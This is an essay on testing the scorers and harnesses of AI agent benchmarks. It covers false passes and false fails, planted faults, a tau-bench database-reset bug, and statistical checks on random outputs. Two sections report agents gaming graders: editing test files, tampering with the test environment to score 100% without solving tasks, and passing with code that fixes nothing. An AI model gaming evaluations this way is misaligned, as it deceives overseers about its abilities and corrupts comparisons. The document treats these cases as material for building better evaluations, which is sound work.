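The tester should work out the alternative solution from the task's instructions before reading the scorer's code. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines 16 scorers, written by an AI agent, that rejected valid solutions. For eight of them, the agent had tested solutions that should pass, but only ones the scorer already allowed. Those tests were not independent of the scorer, just as a backtest check is not independent if its expected profit is the engine's own saved output.

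Scorers make fewer errors of this kind if they check the requirements instead of comparing the final state with one stored answer. In one *AGIBenchmark* task, the agent buys a monitor, a stand and a docking station that must work together and arrive on time. The scorer checks every combination and accepts any that meets the requirements at the lowest total price, including ties.

False fails are easy to mistake for weak models. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on AI agents that rebuild old software, lists 28 faults in its scorers, 24 of them false fails and two false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. They suggest that if several separately generated solutions agree with each other but not with the expected answer, the benchmark may be wrong. But models can share a misunderstanding, so someone still has to read the task.

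An audit by Zhang, Bai and colleagues points the other way. They had an AI model read the scorers for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, and had a second model try to refute what it found. Of the 158 suspected faults that remained, 91 made the scorer too lenient and 29 made it too strict. (The rest were mostly missing checks and crashes.)

The difference may come from the method. Investigating failed runs will mostly turn up false fails, while reading a scorer's code for gaps will mostly turn up false passes. A tester who uses only one of these methods will probably underestimate the errors that the other finds.

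### Scripted shortcuts

False passes remained even after Shi and colleagues repeatedly audited and repaired their tasks. An AI judge reviewed 1,414 runs on the final 82 tasks. It labelled nine as gaming the scorer and 39 as false negatives caused by faults in the scorer or the infrastructure. Shi and colleagues conclude that about 97% of the scorers' verdicts are correct.

That percentage is high partly because most of the runs were ordinary failures, which are easy to score correctly. The judge counted 1,232 of them, which leaves 134 genuine passes. The scorers therefore passed 143 runs, nine of them (6%) falsely. If all 39 false negatives were correct solutions, the scorers also rejected 39 of 173 correct solutions, or 23%. The true share may be lower, because an infrastructure fault can stop a run before the agent solves anything.

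A tester can look for false passes by running scripted shortcuts, which try to satisfy the scorer without doing the task and should therefore fail. One way to find shortcuts is to list everything the scorer reads and everything the agent can change. Anything on both lists may allow a shortcut, such as the false claim that R17 is cancelled. The scorer may also miss damage if the agent can change something it doesn't read, as when the agent cancels R18 too.

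In *Anchor*, agents buy goods and can edit the prices on their own purchase orders. The scorer therefore calculates spending from the suppliers' offers and separately checks that the price on each order is right.

The tests themselves belong on the list if the agent can change them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, without completing any task, because it had access to the files that contained the tests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite a later exploit in which an agent that could modify the environment where the tests ran scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving anything. The reference solution and the do-nothing agent can't reveal this kind of weakness, since neither interferes with the tests.

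A shortcut that passes can also show what a score measures. Zhang, Kweon and Han wrote a script for their project benchmark that attempts every step the user asks for and remembers nothing. On its own, the script would fail every project, because each includes requests that the agent should decline. With a module that refuses forbidden steps, it scored 1.00 when the module had the exact plan and 0.99 when an AI model had worked out the plan from the user's instructions. On ten-step projects, the language model Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 with the module and 0.38 without it. The 0.98 is therefore almost no evidence of Qwen's own ability, and Zhang, Kweon and Han interpret it as a measure of the module.

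Scripted shortcuts, like other known-answer tests, cover only the cases someone thought of. For *AGIBenchmark*, four reviewers searched for ways to pass without meeting the task's requirements, and wrote unusual correct solutions to see whether the scorers were too strict. Zhu, Wang and colleagues fixed every problem the reviewers found before running any of the models in the comparison.

### Models that look for weaknesses

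The price path in a backtest doesn't react to the engine, so if the engine mishandles one rare kind of candle, the fault affects the results only as often as that candle occurs. But a capable model under evaluation may find a weakness in how it is scored and use it wherever it can.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) describes cheating that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in its own logs. It distinguishes two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent gets information it wouldn't have in the situation the task imitates, such as a published answer. In grader gaming, the agent finds a way to score well without solving the intended task.

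Hamin and Edelman define cheating by the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or whether the instructions prohibited its actions. This definition suits a tester, who only has to decide whether a run should count. Hamin and Edelman also warn that loopholes make comparisons unfair by penalising models that stick to the intended task.

Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. For example, Hamin and Edelman found that o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks with code that clearly wouldn't have fixed the problem. They found no such passes for the other models. Attempts were much more common. Several models edited the tests, which had no effect because the harness restored the original files before scoring.

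A tester can check that defence with a known-answer test, in which a script changes a test file and should get the same score as it would without the change. If someone later removes the step that restores the files, the test will fail. Developers can add a similar test for each new kind of cheating they find in their logs, much as NautilusTrader's developers do for past bugs.

Estimating a scorer's error rate from a random sample of outputs is also riskier when models may cheat. A model that searches for the scorer's mistakes produces outputs unlike those in the sample, and the error rate on them could be much higher. Hamin and Edelman mention research in which more capable models generally cheated more on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks. A scorer that was accurate for older models may therefore be less accurate for newer, more capable ones.

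Repeated attempts can have a similar effect without any intent to cheat. Suppose a model can't solve a task, but each attempt has a 1% chance of a false pass. If it keeps trying until the scorer accepts an attempt, it has a 63% chance of passing within 100 attempts.

Backtests have a milder form of this problem. A trader who uses a computer to try thousands of rules on the same prices will tend to select any that profit from a fault in the engine. The look-ahead error described earlier, for instance, would lead the trader to favour rules that buy after prices rise.

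Backtests also usually leave out how prices react to the trader's own orders. Löw and colleagues assume that they don't react. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at each of $103, $104 and $105. Someone who buys 300 shares pays $104 on average, but a backtest that fills the whole order at the opening price of $103 understates the cost by $300. The assumption would be harmless for an order of ten shares, which would fill entirely at $103.

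A backtest that ignores how an order moves prices tends to make results look too good, and so does an agent task with loopholes its developers haven't anticipated. The backtest engine or the task's scorer can still pass all its known-answer tests. The effect on prices is easier to allow for, because a developer can add a rule that fills larger orders at worse prices and test it with worked examples. Nobody has a comparable rule for predicting which loopholes a new model will find.

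## Checking that the tests would notice a fault

A harness may pass all its known-answer tests because it is correct, or because the tests are too weak to detect its faults. A tester can check by planting a fault, which means deliberately putting a single known defect into the harness and rerunning the tests. If none of the tests fails, they would probably miss a similar accidental fault. Software engineers have long used this method, which they call mutation testing, and they call each broken copy of the program a mutant.

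In this exercise, done on paper, the five-bar price path caught all eight wrong combinations of fill time and fees. It needed an extra bar to catch the engine that ignored the 5% threshold.

### Three faults in a small scorer

Suppose a scorer reads the number after "Answer:", compares it with the key and returns 1 or 0. If the key is missing, the scorer raises an error, because nobody can score an output without a key. It has four tests:

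| Test | Output | Key | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answer: 42 | 42 | 1 |
| B | Answer: 24 | 42 | 0 |
| C | Answer: 142 | 42 | 0 |
| D | Answer: 42 | Missing | An error |

The tester first confirms that the unchanged scorer passes all four. Then the tester plants one fault, runs the tests, restores the original code and goes on to the next fault:

| Planted fault | Tests that catch it |
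|---|---|
| The scorer returns 1 for everything | B, C and D |
| The scorer accepts any number that contains the key's digits | C |
| The scorer catches its own errors and returns 0 | D |

Together the tests catch all three faults. Test A alone, which amounts to scoring the answer key, catches none. Removing either C or D would let one of the faults go unnoticed. B catches nothing that C and D miss, but it is still worth keeping because it takes almost no effort to run and might catch a fault other than the three planted ones.

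Some changes to the code don't affect its results. If the tester replaces "equal to 42" with "at least 42 and at most 42", the scorer treats every number as it did before, so no test can catch the change and it shouldn't count against the tests. In a larger program, it can be hard to tell whether an uncaught change is harmless or the tests are weak.

### A scorer that overwrote the agent's work

In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, first published in October 2026, Junjie Chen plants faults in the scorer of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The audit also describes a real fault that had added almost 29 percentage points to the success rate in Chen's own experiment.

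For each task, tau-bench stores a list of reference actions, such as cancelling a booking. After a run, the scorer works out whether the agent left the database in the right state:

1. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the database as the agent left it.
2. It resets the database to its starting state.
3. It carries out the reference actions.
4. It computes a hash of the result and compares the two.

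The scorer also checks that the agent's messages contain certain required text, such as an amount. Its verdict on the database is correct because it hashed the agent's database before the reset. But it never restores the agent's database, so anything that reads the database afterwards finds the reference solution.

Take the customer who wants to cancel booking R17, and an agent that says goodbye without doing anything. If a harness scores this run twice, the database check gives two different verdicts:

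| | Database before scoring | Reference result | Verdict | Database after scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scoring | R17 active | R17 cancelled | Fail | R17 cancelled |
| Second scoring | R17 cancelled | R17 cancelled | Pass | R17 cancelled |

The benchmark's own software uses only the first verdict, so this mechanism doesn't affect the scores it reports. Junjie Chen's harness called the scorer again after each session ended and recorded the second verdict.

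Two users of tau-bench had already reported side effects of scoring. In May 2026, Bhartendu-Kumar proposed a fix, off by default, that preserves the agent's data. YangzeLiu pointed out that the scorer also adds the reference actions to the record of what the agent did, and found these additions in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in a public archive of runs. In 58 records, the complete reference solution appeared even though the agent had made no tool calls.

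### What the fault did to the results

Junjie Chen had collected 4,320 runs on 30 retail tasks, with four agents, six AI models playing the customer, two languages and three repetitions. Of these, 4,194 passed the database check. In 137 runs the agent had reached the step limit, which ended the session without triggering the fault. The fault should have made the other 4,183 pass whatever the agent did, so the database check measured nothing in those runs.

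Chen couldn't repeat the runs because the company serving the models offered neither a working random seed nor fixed model versions. Instead, Chen replayed each agent's recorded tool calls on a clean database and compared the result with the reference. The replay seems trustworthy, since all 33,402 tool replies matched the recorded ones character for character and the 137 unaffected runs kept their original verdicts.

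After this correction, 2,883 runs passed the database check. The overall success rate, which also depends on the required text, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. 1,244 successes became failures, and no failure became a success.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | −33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | −24.0 |
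| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | −33.1 |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third. Its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to be meaningful, and so is Qwen3.7-Plus's corrected lead of 1.2 points over Qwen3.8-Max. But both Qwen models now score significantly higher than DeepSeek. The 95% confidence interval for Qwen3.7-Plus's lead over DeepSeek runs from 2.0 to 15.6 points.

Subtracting 29 points from every agent would not have corrected the comparison, because the fault raised scores most for the agents that most often left the database wrong. The effect also varied between tasks. The median task lost 19 points, and nine of the 30 lost more than 40.

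### Eight checks for a scorer

A known-answer test that scores a run once and checks only the verdict can't catch this fault, because the verdict is correct. The tester also has to check what the scorer leaves behind. Junjie Chen's suite therefore combines five invariants, which must hold for every task, with three controls whose correct verdicts are known. The short names below are for convenience.

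| Check | Type | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| No side effects | Invariant | Scoring doesn't change the state that the scorer is judging |
| Repeat | Invariant | Scoring twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state |
| Order | Invariant | The verdict doesn't depend on the order in which the harness scores the runs |
| Error | Invariant | If the scorer fails partway, it restores the state and passes the error on |
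| Final state | Invariant | After the session ends, the environment holds what the agent left, and nobody has added actions to the record |
| Unsolved | Control | A run that achieves nothing fails, and so does one that only says the required text |
| Solved | Control | The reference solution passes |
| Spelling | Control | An accepted alternative spelling passes |

The final-state check catches the tau-bench fault directly. Scoring twice can miss it unless the tester compares the record of actions as well as the verdicts and the database. When the agent has already carried out the reference solution, both verdicts are passes and the database is the same each time, but the record of actions has grown.

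A backtest engine could have a similar fault. To value a share that the trader still owns, the engine might record a sale at the latest close and fail to delete it. The first profit statement would be right, but on the next bar the engine's records would show the share as already sold.

### Planting 21 faults in the scorer

Junjie Chen then planted seven kinds of fault, with three variants of each, to measure what the suite would catch:

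| Kind of planted fault | Check that some variant would escape without |
|---|---|
| Changes the database and never restores it | Unsolved |
| Restores the database only if scoring succeeds | Error |
| Restores the database but not the record of actions | None, because several checks catch it |
| Lets earlier runs influence the verdict | Order |
| Passes everything | Unsolved |
| Ignores the database | Unsolved |
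| Requires an exact text match | Spelling |

Each of the 21 variants went into three targets: the retail scorer, the airline scorer and a small artificial benchmark that Chen wrote for the purpose. The retail and airline tasks share scoring code, so the targets are not fully independent. In six of the 63 combinations of variant and target, Chen's probes couldn't distinguish the altered scorer from the original, so the main result leaves those six out.

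The suite caught 54 of the remaining 57 planted faults. It flagged nothing when run on a repaired scorer with no planted fault. This control matters because a suite that flagged every scorer would have caught all 57.

Four basic checks caught 34 faults. They compared the database before and after scoring, compared the record of actions, compared the verdicts of two scorings, and ran the solved and unsolved controls. The full suite caught 20 more, nine with the order check, six with the error check and five with the spelling check. Comparing two verdicts without comparing the state caught nothing. The basic checks are weakened parts of the full suite, so the full suite was bound to do at least as well, and the comparison is useful for showing which faults the basic checks missed.

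The full suite took 1.72 times as long as the basic checks on the retail scorer (654 seconds instead of 381) and 1.78 times as long on the airline scorer. None of these runs called an AI model, so the extra time is small compared with the time needed for thousands of agent runs.

Four of the eight checks caught nothing that the others missed. One of the four was the final-state check, which is the most direct test for the real fault. Dropping it because of this result would be unwise, since the result depends on which faults Chen happened to plant.

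For the same reason, catching 54 out of 57 faults doesn't mean the suite would catch 95% of unknown bugs. As Junjie Chen states, the author constructed every fault, and their mix isn't evidence of how common each kind is in real scorers. Two of the faults closely resemble real code. The original tau-bench scorer set off the same checks as the planted fault that never restores the database. With Bhartendu-Kumar's fix switched on, the scorer set off the same checks as the fault that restores the database but not the record of actions.

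### Faults that the suite missed

All three misses came from one variant, a scorer that suppresses its own errors. The error check deliberately makes the scorer fail partway, then tests whether the database has been restored. If the scorer suppresses the failure, the check finds no error to examine, so it records "not applicable" instead of catching the fault.

Test D in the small example avoids this trap because it expects an error and treats any other result as a failure. Other tests that deliberately trigger an error can do the same. Inspect Evals advises developers to let errors stop the run unless there is a clear reason to handle them, which prevents the problem in the code itself.

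The checks also miss the "142" problem, in which the tau-bench scorer accepts a required number even if it appears inside a longer one. Junjie Chen compared this scorer with a version that matches only whole numbers, and all eight checks gave the same results on both because none included an output with a nearly right number. The corrected success rate of 65.5% still relies on the lenient matching, so it may be too high.

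Chen also tried to use the suite on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, and failed. The solved control requires the correct final state, but AppWorld builds that state only inside its own run loop, and an outside program can't reconstruct it from the recorded calls. Three of 21 tasks looked usable, but only because the reconstruction was faulty. Chen therefore reports no detection rate for AppWorld. A benchmark's developers could remove this obstacle by providing a function that returns the environment in the state the reference solution produces.

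### Planting faults in correct solutions

A tester can also put faults into reference solutions instead of the scorer, to check that the scorer rejects every broken copy. La, Jo and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *GameEngineBench*. The benchmark has 110 tasks in which an agent adds a missing feature to an Unreal Engine 5 game, and hidden tests decide whether the feature works.

The hidden tests for 72 of the tasks rejected 550 of 567 broken copies of the reference solutions, or 97.0%. Each copy had one fault. An AI model helped draft the faults, and a review removed any that didn't make the solution wrong.

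La and colleagues call this figure an upper bound for new bugs, because they had used the same broken copies to find and repair weak tests. They may have overfitted the tests to those faults, the way traders overfit rules to past prices. For a fairer estimate, a tester can set some planted faults aside and use them only after the tests are final.

Of the 17 broken copies that passed, 13 did so because the tests ran the broken code but didn't check its effects closely enough. In one game, for example, a timer should repeatedly send in computer-controlled players, but the broken copy sends them in once and stops. It passes because the hidden test checks only that the timer is running just after the match starts. Letting the clock run until the second wave is due would catch the fault. In three other cases, no test reached the broken code, and in one, the tests couldn't reliably create the conditions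 that would reveal the fault.

Planted faults also show whether resource-intensive tests are worth running. Some of the hidden tests call a single function, while others run a whole game session in which a server and several players' computers each hold their own copy of the game. Of 67 faults that broke communication between those copies, the tests caught 65, 51 of them only by inspecting a player's copy.

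Agents may make different mistakes from the planted ones, so La and colleagues also compared the tests on real submissions. Of 493 submissions that passed all the simpler tests, 209 (42%) failed at least one test in a full session. Without the full-session tests, each agent would have scored 13 to 21 points higher, and the ranking would have been different.

### Where the expected values come from

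Planted faults can't reveal that the expected values are wrong. Suppose a backtest engine is meant to fill orders at the next open but fills them at the signal bar's close. On the five-bar path it reports −7, and a tester saves that as the expected result. If someone plants a fault that drops one fee, the engine reports −6 and the test catches it. The test will catch every planted fault that changes the result, so it appears to be excellent even though its expected value is wrong.

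The test will also fail when a developer corrects the fill time, because the engine will then report −10. A developer who trusts the test may undo the correction.

Saving current output is still useful for checking whether a deliberate change has affected anything else. *evals are not tests*, from the software consultancy JUXT, describes an unstable program that had fewer than a hundred tests. The developer wrote new ones for this purpose that recorded its existing behaviour, "wrong behaviour included". After 1,900 tests, the launch went smoothly. Keeping such tests in a separate folder, with a name like "current behaviour", makes later readers less likely to take a pass as evidence that the output is correct.

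For a known-answer test, the tester can store the derivation beside the expected value. For the five-bar path, one line is enough: "104 − 112 − 2 × 1 = −10, orders fill at the next open." When the test fails, a reviewer can redo the arithmetic and decide whether to change the code, the value or the rule. A command that replaces all the expected values with the program's latest output skips that decision, so it shouldn't be available for these tests.

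Tests are harder to keep independent of the scorer if the same AI coding agent writes both. Inspect Evals encourages contributors to use coding agents but requires a person to review and test all the production code the agents write. That person could also work out some of the expected scores independently.

### When to rerun the tests

Tests with scripted outputs need no AI model, so it is practical to run them after every change to the code, prompts, answer key or installed packages. Automating this takes an extra step in at least one common setup. Inspect Evals refers developers of new evaluations to a template whose automatic checks cover matters such as formatting and data types but don't run the tests, which developers are expected to run on their own machines. The main Inspect Evals repository does run its tests automatically, with the slow ones run nightly.

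Inspect Evals applies stricter rules to some evaluations through its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*. The standard requires tests for any custom tool or scorer, and for code that fetches outside resources such as datasets.

An answer key can change even if the code doesn't, because many evaluations download their data each time they run. Inspect Evals recommends pinning each dataset to an exact version. When developers move to a newer version, they should rerun the known-answer tests, including the one that scores the whole answer key.

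The machine can affect the result too. When La and colleagues regraded all 1,210 submissions on fresh machines, every overall verdict stayed the same, but 10 of 11,307 individual test results changed. Four of their tests are sensitive to how busy the machine is. Tests like these need to be repeated a few times before anyone treats a new failure as a bug.

Checks with planted faults can run less often, mainly after changes to the scorer or its tests. A tester can store each fault as a small patch and have a script apply it, run the tests and remove it. If a patch no longer applies because someone has rewritten the code, the tester has to recreate the fault in the new code. Otherwise the script may report a pass or a failure for a fault that was never planted.

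### Version numbers for scores

After a developer corrects a scorer, readers need to know which scores came from the old version. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives every task a label such as 3-B. The number goes up when a change could make new results incomparable with old ones, and the letter advances when a change affects how users run the task.

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives an example using MLE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning tasks. A new run is labelled 4-B, and an earlier one is numbered 3. Before comparing the two scores, the user should check the benchmark's changelog to see what changed.

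*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests semantic versioning, a convention from ordinary software. In 1.0.0, the first digit changes after a significant redesign, the middle one after additions or adjustments, and the last after a bug fix. This convention suits scorers poorly. Restoring the database in tau-bench is a bug fix, but it would have changed the success rate in Junjie Chen's experiment by 29 points. A reader would hardly expect so large a difference between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1. The Inspect Evals scheme is safer because it goes by the effect on the results, however small the change to the code.

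A new version doesn't require new model runs if the old logs contain everything the corrected scorer needs, because the developer can score those logs again. Chen's replay was possible because the harness had recorded every tool call, and a log with only final verdicts would not have been enough.

### Official guidance on debugging

The most detailed American guidance on running benchmarks is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the first public version of a document called AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. No final version appears to have followed by early December. In November, the same NIST centre opened comments on a separate draft with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (Uplift is the extent to which AI improves what people can do.)

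The International Network, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union, builds on the AI 800-2 draft in a document for outside evaluators who run existing evaluations. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it in July as the Network's first document on best practice. The document does not cover agent evaluations, although the Network notes that many of the recommendations also apply to them.

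The International Network recommends alternating small debugging runs with larger ones before starting the full evaluation. Evaluators should keep complete logs and record the exact version of the code. Section C.4 describes debugging as continuing throughout the evaluation. Evaluators should look for problems by reading transcripts, running automated checks and comparing their results with existing evidence. When they find a problem, they should document it, decide whether to rerun the affected parts, and record any remedy.

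The sections on writing, running and debugging evaluation code don't mention known-answer tests or planted faults, and the methods they do recommend could miss some of the faults described here. The Network suggests reading transcripts, especially those of failed or unusual runs, but Junjie Chen's fault turned failures into successes, so an evaluator would have had to read some successful runs to notice it.

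Comparing results with published scores can also miss an error, because published scores that came from the same harness may contain it too, as with the MATH solutions that the LM Evaluation Harness marked wrong. The Network advises evaluators to use common software, partly to reduce the risk of one-off coding errors, but following this advice makes shared errors more likely.

Section C.4 covers a problem that known-answer tests can't detect. A provider may serve a model in a degraded state, such as with the wrong chat template or with its numbers stored at lower precision to save memory. The International Network advises evaluators to run a small set of questions first and investigate if the scores differ substantially from the developer's own.

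## Testing with random outputs whose probability is known

Comparing an early score with the developer's is only a rough check, because nobody can predict a real model's score exactly. The scoring code can still be tested exactly, because the model's output is fixed text by the time that code runs, and ordinary code should give the same text the same score every time.

### Where the randomness comes from

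A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one of them. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so in theory the output never changes.

In practice the output does change, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and that the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the text depends on that token.

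The lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to arithmetic whose results don't depend on the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

People who run a model on their own machines can use this fix. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, offers it as a beta option, according to its *Batch Invariance*. The fix slows the model down. A job that took 26 seconds by default took 42 with the lab's improved version, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an overhead of about 34% in another serving program. According to *GYROval* (2026), companies that sell access to hosted models don't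 currently guarantee identical outputs.

Many hosted models don't let the user choose the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that OpenAI's interface returns an error if a request to a reasoning model sets the temperature, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. This lack of control may matter less than it seems. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated a measurement five times on each of ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only one fixed at temperature zero, and its results agreed with each other no more often than those of the nine models without a temperature setting.

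Small differences early in an agent's run can lead to a different solution. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, covering all 500 tasks ten times for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 19.8% to 25.2% at temperature zero with one scaffold. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 113 of 980 tasks passed in one run at temperature zero and failed in another, though the two runs should have been identical.

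Temperature zero can also change what the evaluation measures. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions in one token and gets each one right 70% of the time. At temperature zero it always gives its most probable answer, so it scores 100%. For agents, temperature zero can lower the score instead. With one scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

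The model is only one source of randomness in a run:

| Source | How it varies | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software draws tokens at random | Script the model |
| Serving | Rounding depends on the batch | Script the model, or use batch-invariant serving |
| Tools | A search returns new results, or a call fails | Return fixed responses, or record each failure |
| Simulated user | An AI model plays the customer | Script the customer |
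| Judge model | An AI model scores the output | Script the verdicts |

The choice of questions is another source of uncertainty, since a benchmark could have contained other questions of the same kind. It affects how much anyone can conclude from the score, but it doesn't make a run unpredictable.

### A scripted model that is right 70% of the time

A scripted model can also give random answers, as long as the tester chooses the probabilities. For each question, the model draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, then returns the right answer if the number is below 0.7 and a wrong one otherwise. The tester then knows that the model's true accuracy is 0.7, which isn't possible with a real model.

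Suppose the tester looks only at the final score. With 1,000 independent questions, the score's standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145. A normal distribution has 99.9% of its probability within 3.29 standard deviations of the mean, so the test should accept scores between 0.652 and 0.748.

This range is narrow enough to catch a big fault. The LM Evaluation Harness once marked about 30% of MATH's own solutions wrong, and a fault of that size would lower the score here to about 0.49. But a fault that loses 2% of right answers lowers the expected score only from 0.7 to 0.686, which is well inside the range, so the test would catch it about once in 100 runs.

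More questions make the range narrower. To catch the 2% fault with 90% power, meaning in 90% of runs, the tester needs

*n* = ((3.29 × √(0.7 × 0.3) + 1.28 × √(0.686 × 0.314)) / 0.014)²

questions, or about 22,500. The first term in the numerator keeps a correct harness inside the range 99.9% of the time. The second moves the faulty harness's expected score far enough outside the range for 90% of its scores to fail. The denominator is the difference between 0.7 and 0.686.

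### Comparing item by item

Checking the score for each question finds the same fault with much less work. The value of *u* determines whether the scripted model answers a question correctly, so the model can record that value with the question's identifier. A few lines of separate code then calculate the expected score for each question (1 if *u* is below 0.7, otherwise 0) and compare it with the harness's score.

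The model answers about 700 of the first 1,000 questions correctly, and the fault turns about 14 of those answers into errors, each of which is a definite mismatch. Each question therefore has a 1.4% chance of revealing the fault, so the tester needs 164 questions for a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 22,500 for the test on the final score.

Item-by-item comparison also helps locate the fault. If all 14 lost answers contain a comma, the harness probably mishandles commas, whereas a low total shows only that something is wrong. A correct harness also never fails the comparison by chance. Item-by-item comparison is therefore the better test whenever the tester can record the draws.

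A random model with recorded draws is a fixed script that a computer wrote. Its advantage over a handwritten script is that it can easily produce thousands of combinations of right answers, wrong answers, errors and retries.

Setting the same random seed again does not always reproduce the original draws, so it can't replace recording them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in an agent environment where tools fail at random, using a fixed script instead of an AI model. They saved the environment partway through a run, restored the copy in a new process with the same seed, and compared how the copy and the original continued. At a 5% failure rate, 9 of 24 restored copies diverged from the original, and at a 20% rate, 20 of 24 did.

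The saved files didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so tools failed at different points after restoration. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position too, all 24 matched. Two weaker checks would have missed the problem, because five copies restored in the same way always agreed with one another and the final verdict on the task was the same in every case.

The scripted model can compute each draw from the seed, the question's identifier and the attempt number; it shouldn't take its draws from one shared sequence, because harnesses often run questions in parallel. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) use this principle for a benchmark in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The task's identifier and the seed determine all the data, so the scorer can regenerate the correct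 records when needed.

### Checking the reported uncertainty

Some harness outputs, mainly 95% confidence intervals, are claims about what would happen over many runs, so no single run can confirm them. The ten-item run described earlier can confirm that the code follows the interval formula, but not that intervals from this formula contain the true accuracy 95% of the time.

A tester can check that by simulation:

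1. Generate the scores of 1,000 questions with the 0.7 model.
2. Have the harness calculate its 95% interval.
3. Record whether the interval contains 0.7.
4. Repeat until there are 2,000 simulated evaluations, and calculate the share of intervals that contained 0.7.

This share is called the coverage. If the true coverage is 95%, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so a correct method should usually land between 94% and 96%. The simulation needs two million scores, but it takes very little time because the scores can go straight to the code that calculates intervals.

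An accuracy of 0.7 is an easy case, and a tester who tries nothing else may approve a poor method. For independent questions scored 0 or 1, there is no need to simulate, because the exact coverage is the total probability of all the scores whose intervals contain the truth. The table compares the ordinary interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the Wilson interval:

| Questions | True accuracy | Ordinary interval | Wilson interval |
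|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 0.70 | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 87.7% | 96.6% |

The ordinary interval fails badly in the bottom row. If a model with a true accuracy of 0.95 gets 98 of 100 questions right, the interval runs from 0.953 to 1.007, which excludes the true accuracy and includes impossible values above 1. If the model gets all 100 right, the interval has zero width.

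In the middle row, the score can only change in steps of 0.01, so even a sound method can't have exactly 95% coverage at every accuracy. A tester who requires coverage of 94% to 96% would often reject a correct Wilson interval. The tester should either simulate large evaluations or use the exact coverage as the expected value.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations of this kind with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, ordinary 95% intervals, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals both did well even with few questions, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either.

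The tester also has to decide which true value the interval should contain. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Suppose a model always answers the same 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly and always gets the other 300 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 0.7 on every run, but the harness reports an interval from 0.672 to 0.728. That interval is far too wide for benchmark accuracy but fine for generalized accuracy, because another 1,000 questions might have included more hard ones.

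A coverage test for generalized accuracy must therefore draw new questions in every simulated evaluation. The distinction doesn't matter with the 0.7 model, since every question has the same probability of being answered correctly. It matters when some questions are harder than others.

### Questions that share a source text

Reading tests often include several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten questions about ten different passages.

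This can be simulated with 100 texts that have ten questions each. Every simulated evaluation draws a new success probability for each text from a distribution with a mean of 0.7 and uses it for all ten of that text's questions. A beta distribution with parameters 2.8 and 1.2 has the right mean and gives a correlation of *ρ* = 0.2 between the scores of two questions on the same text.

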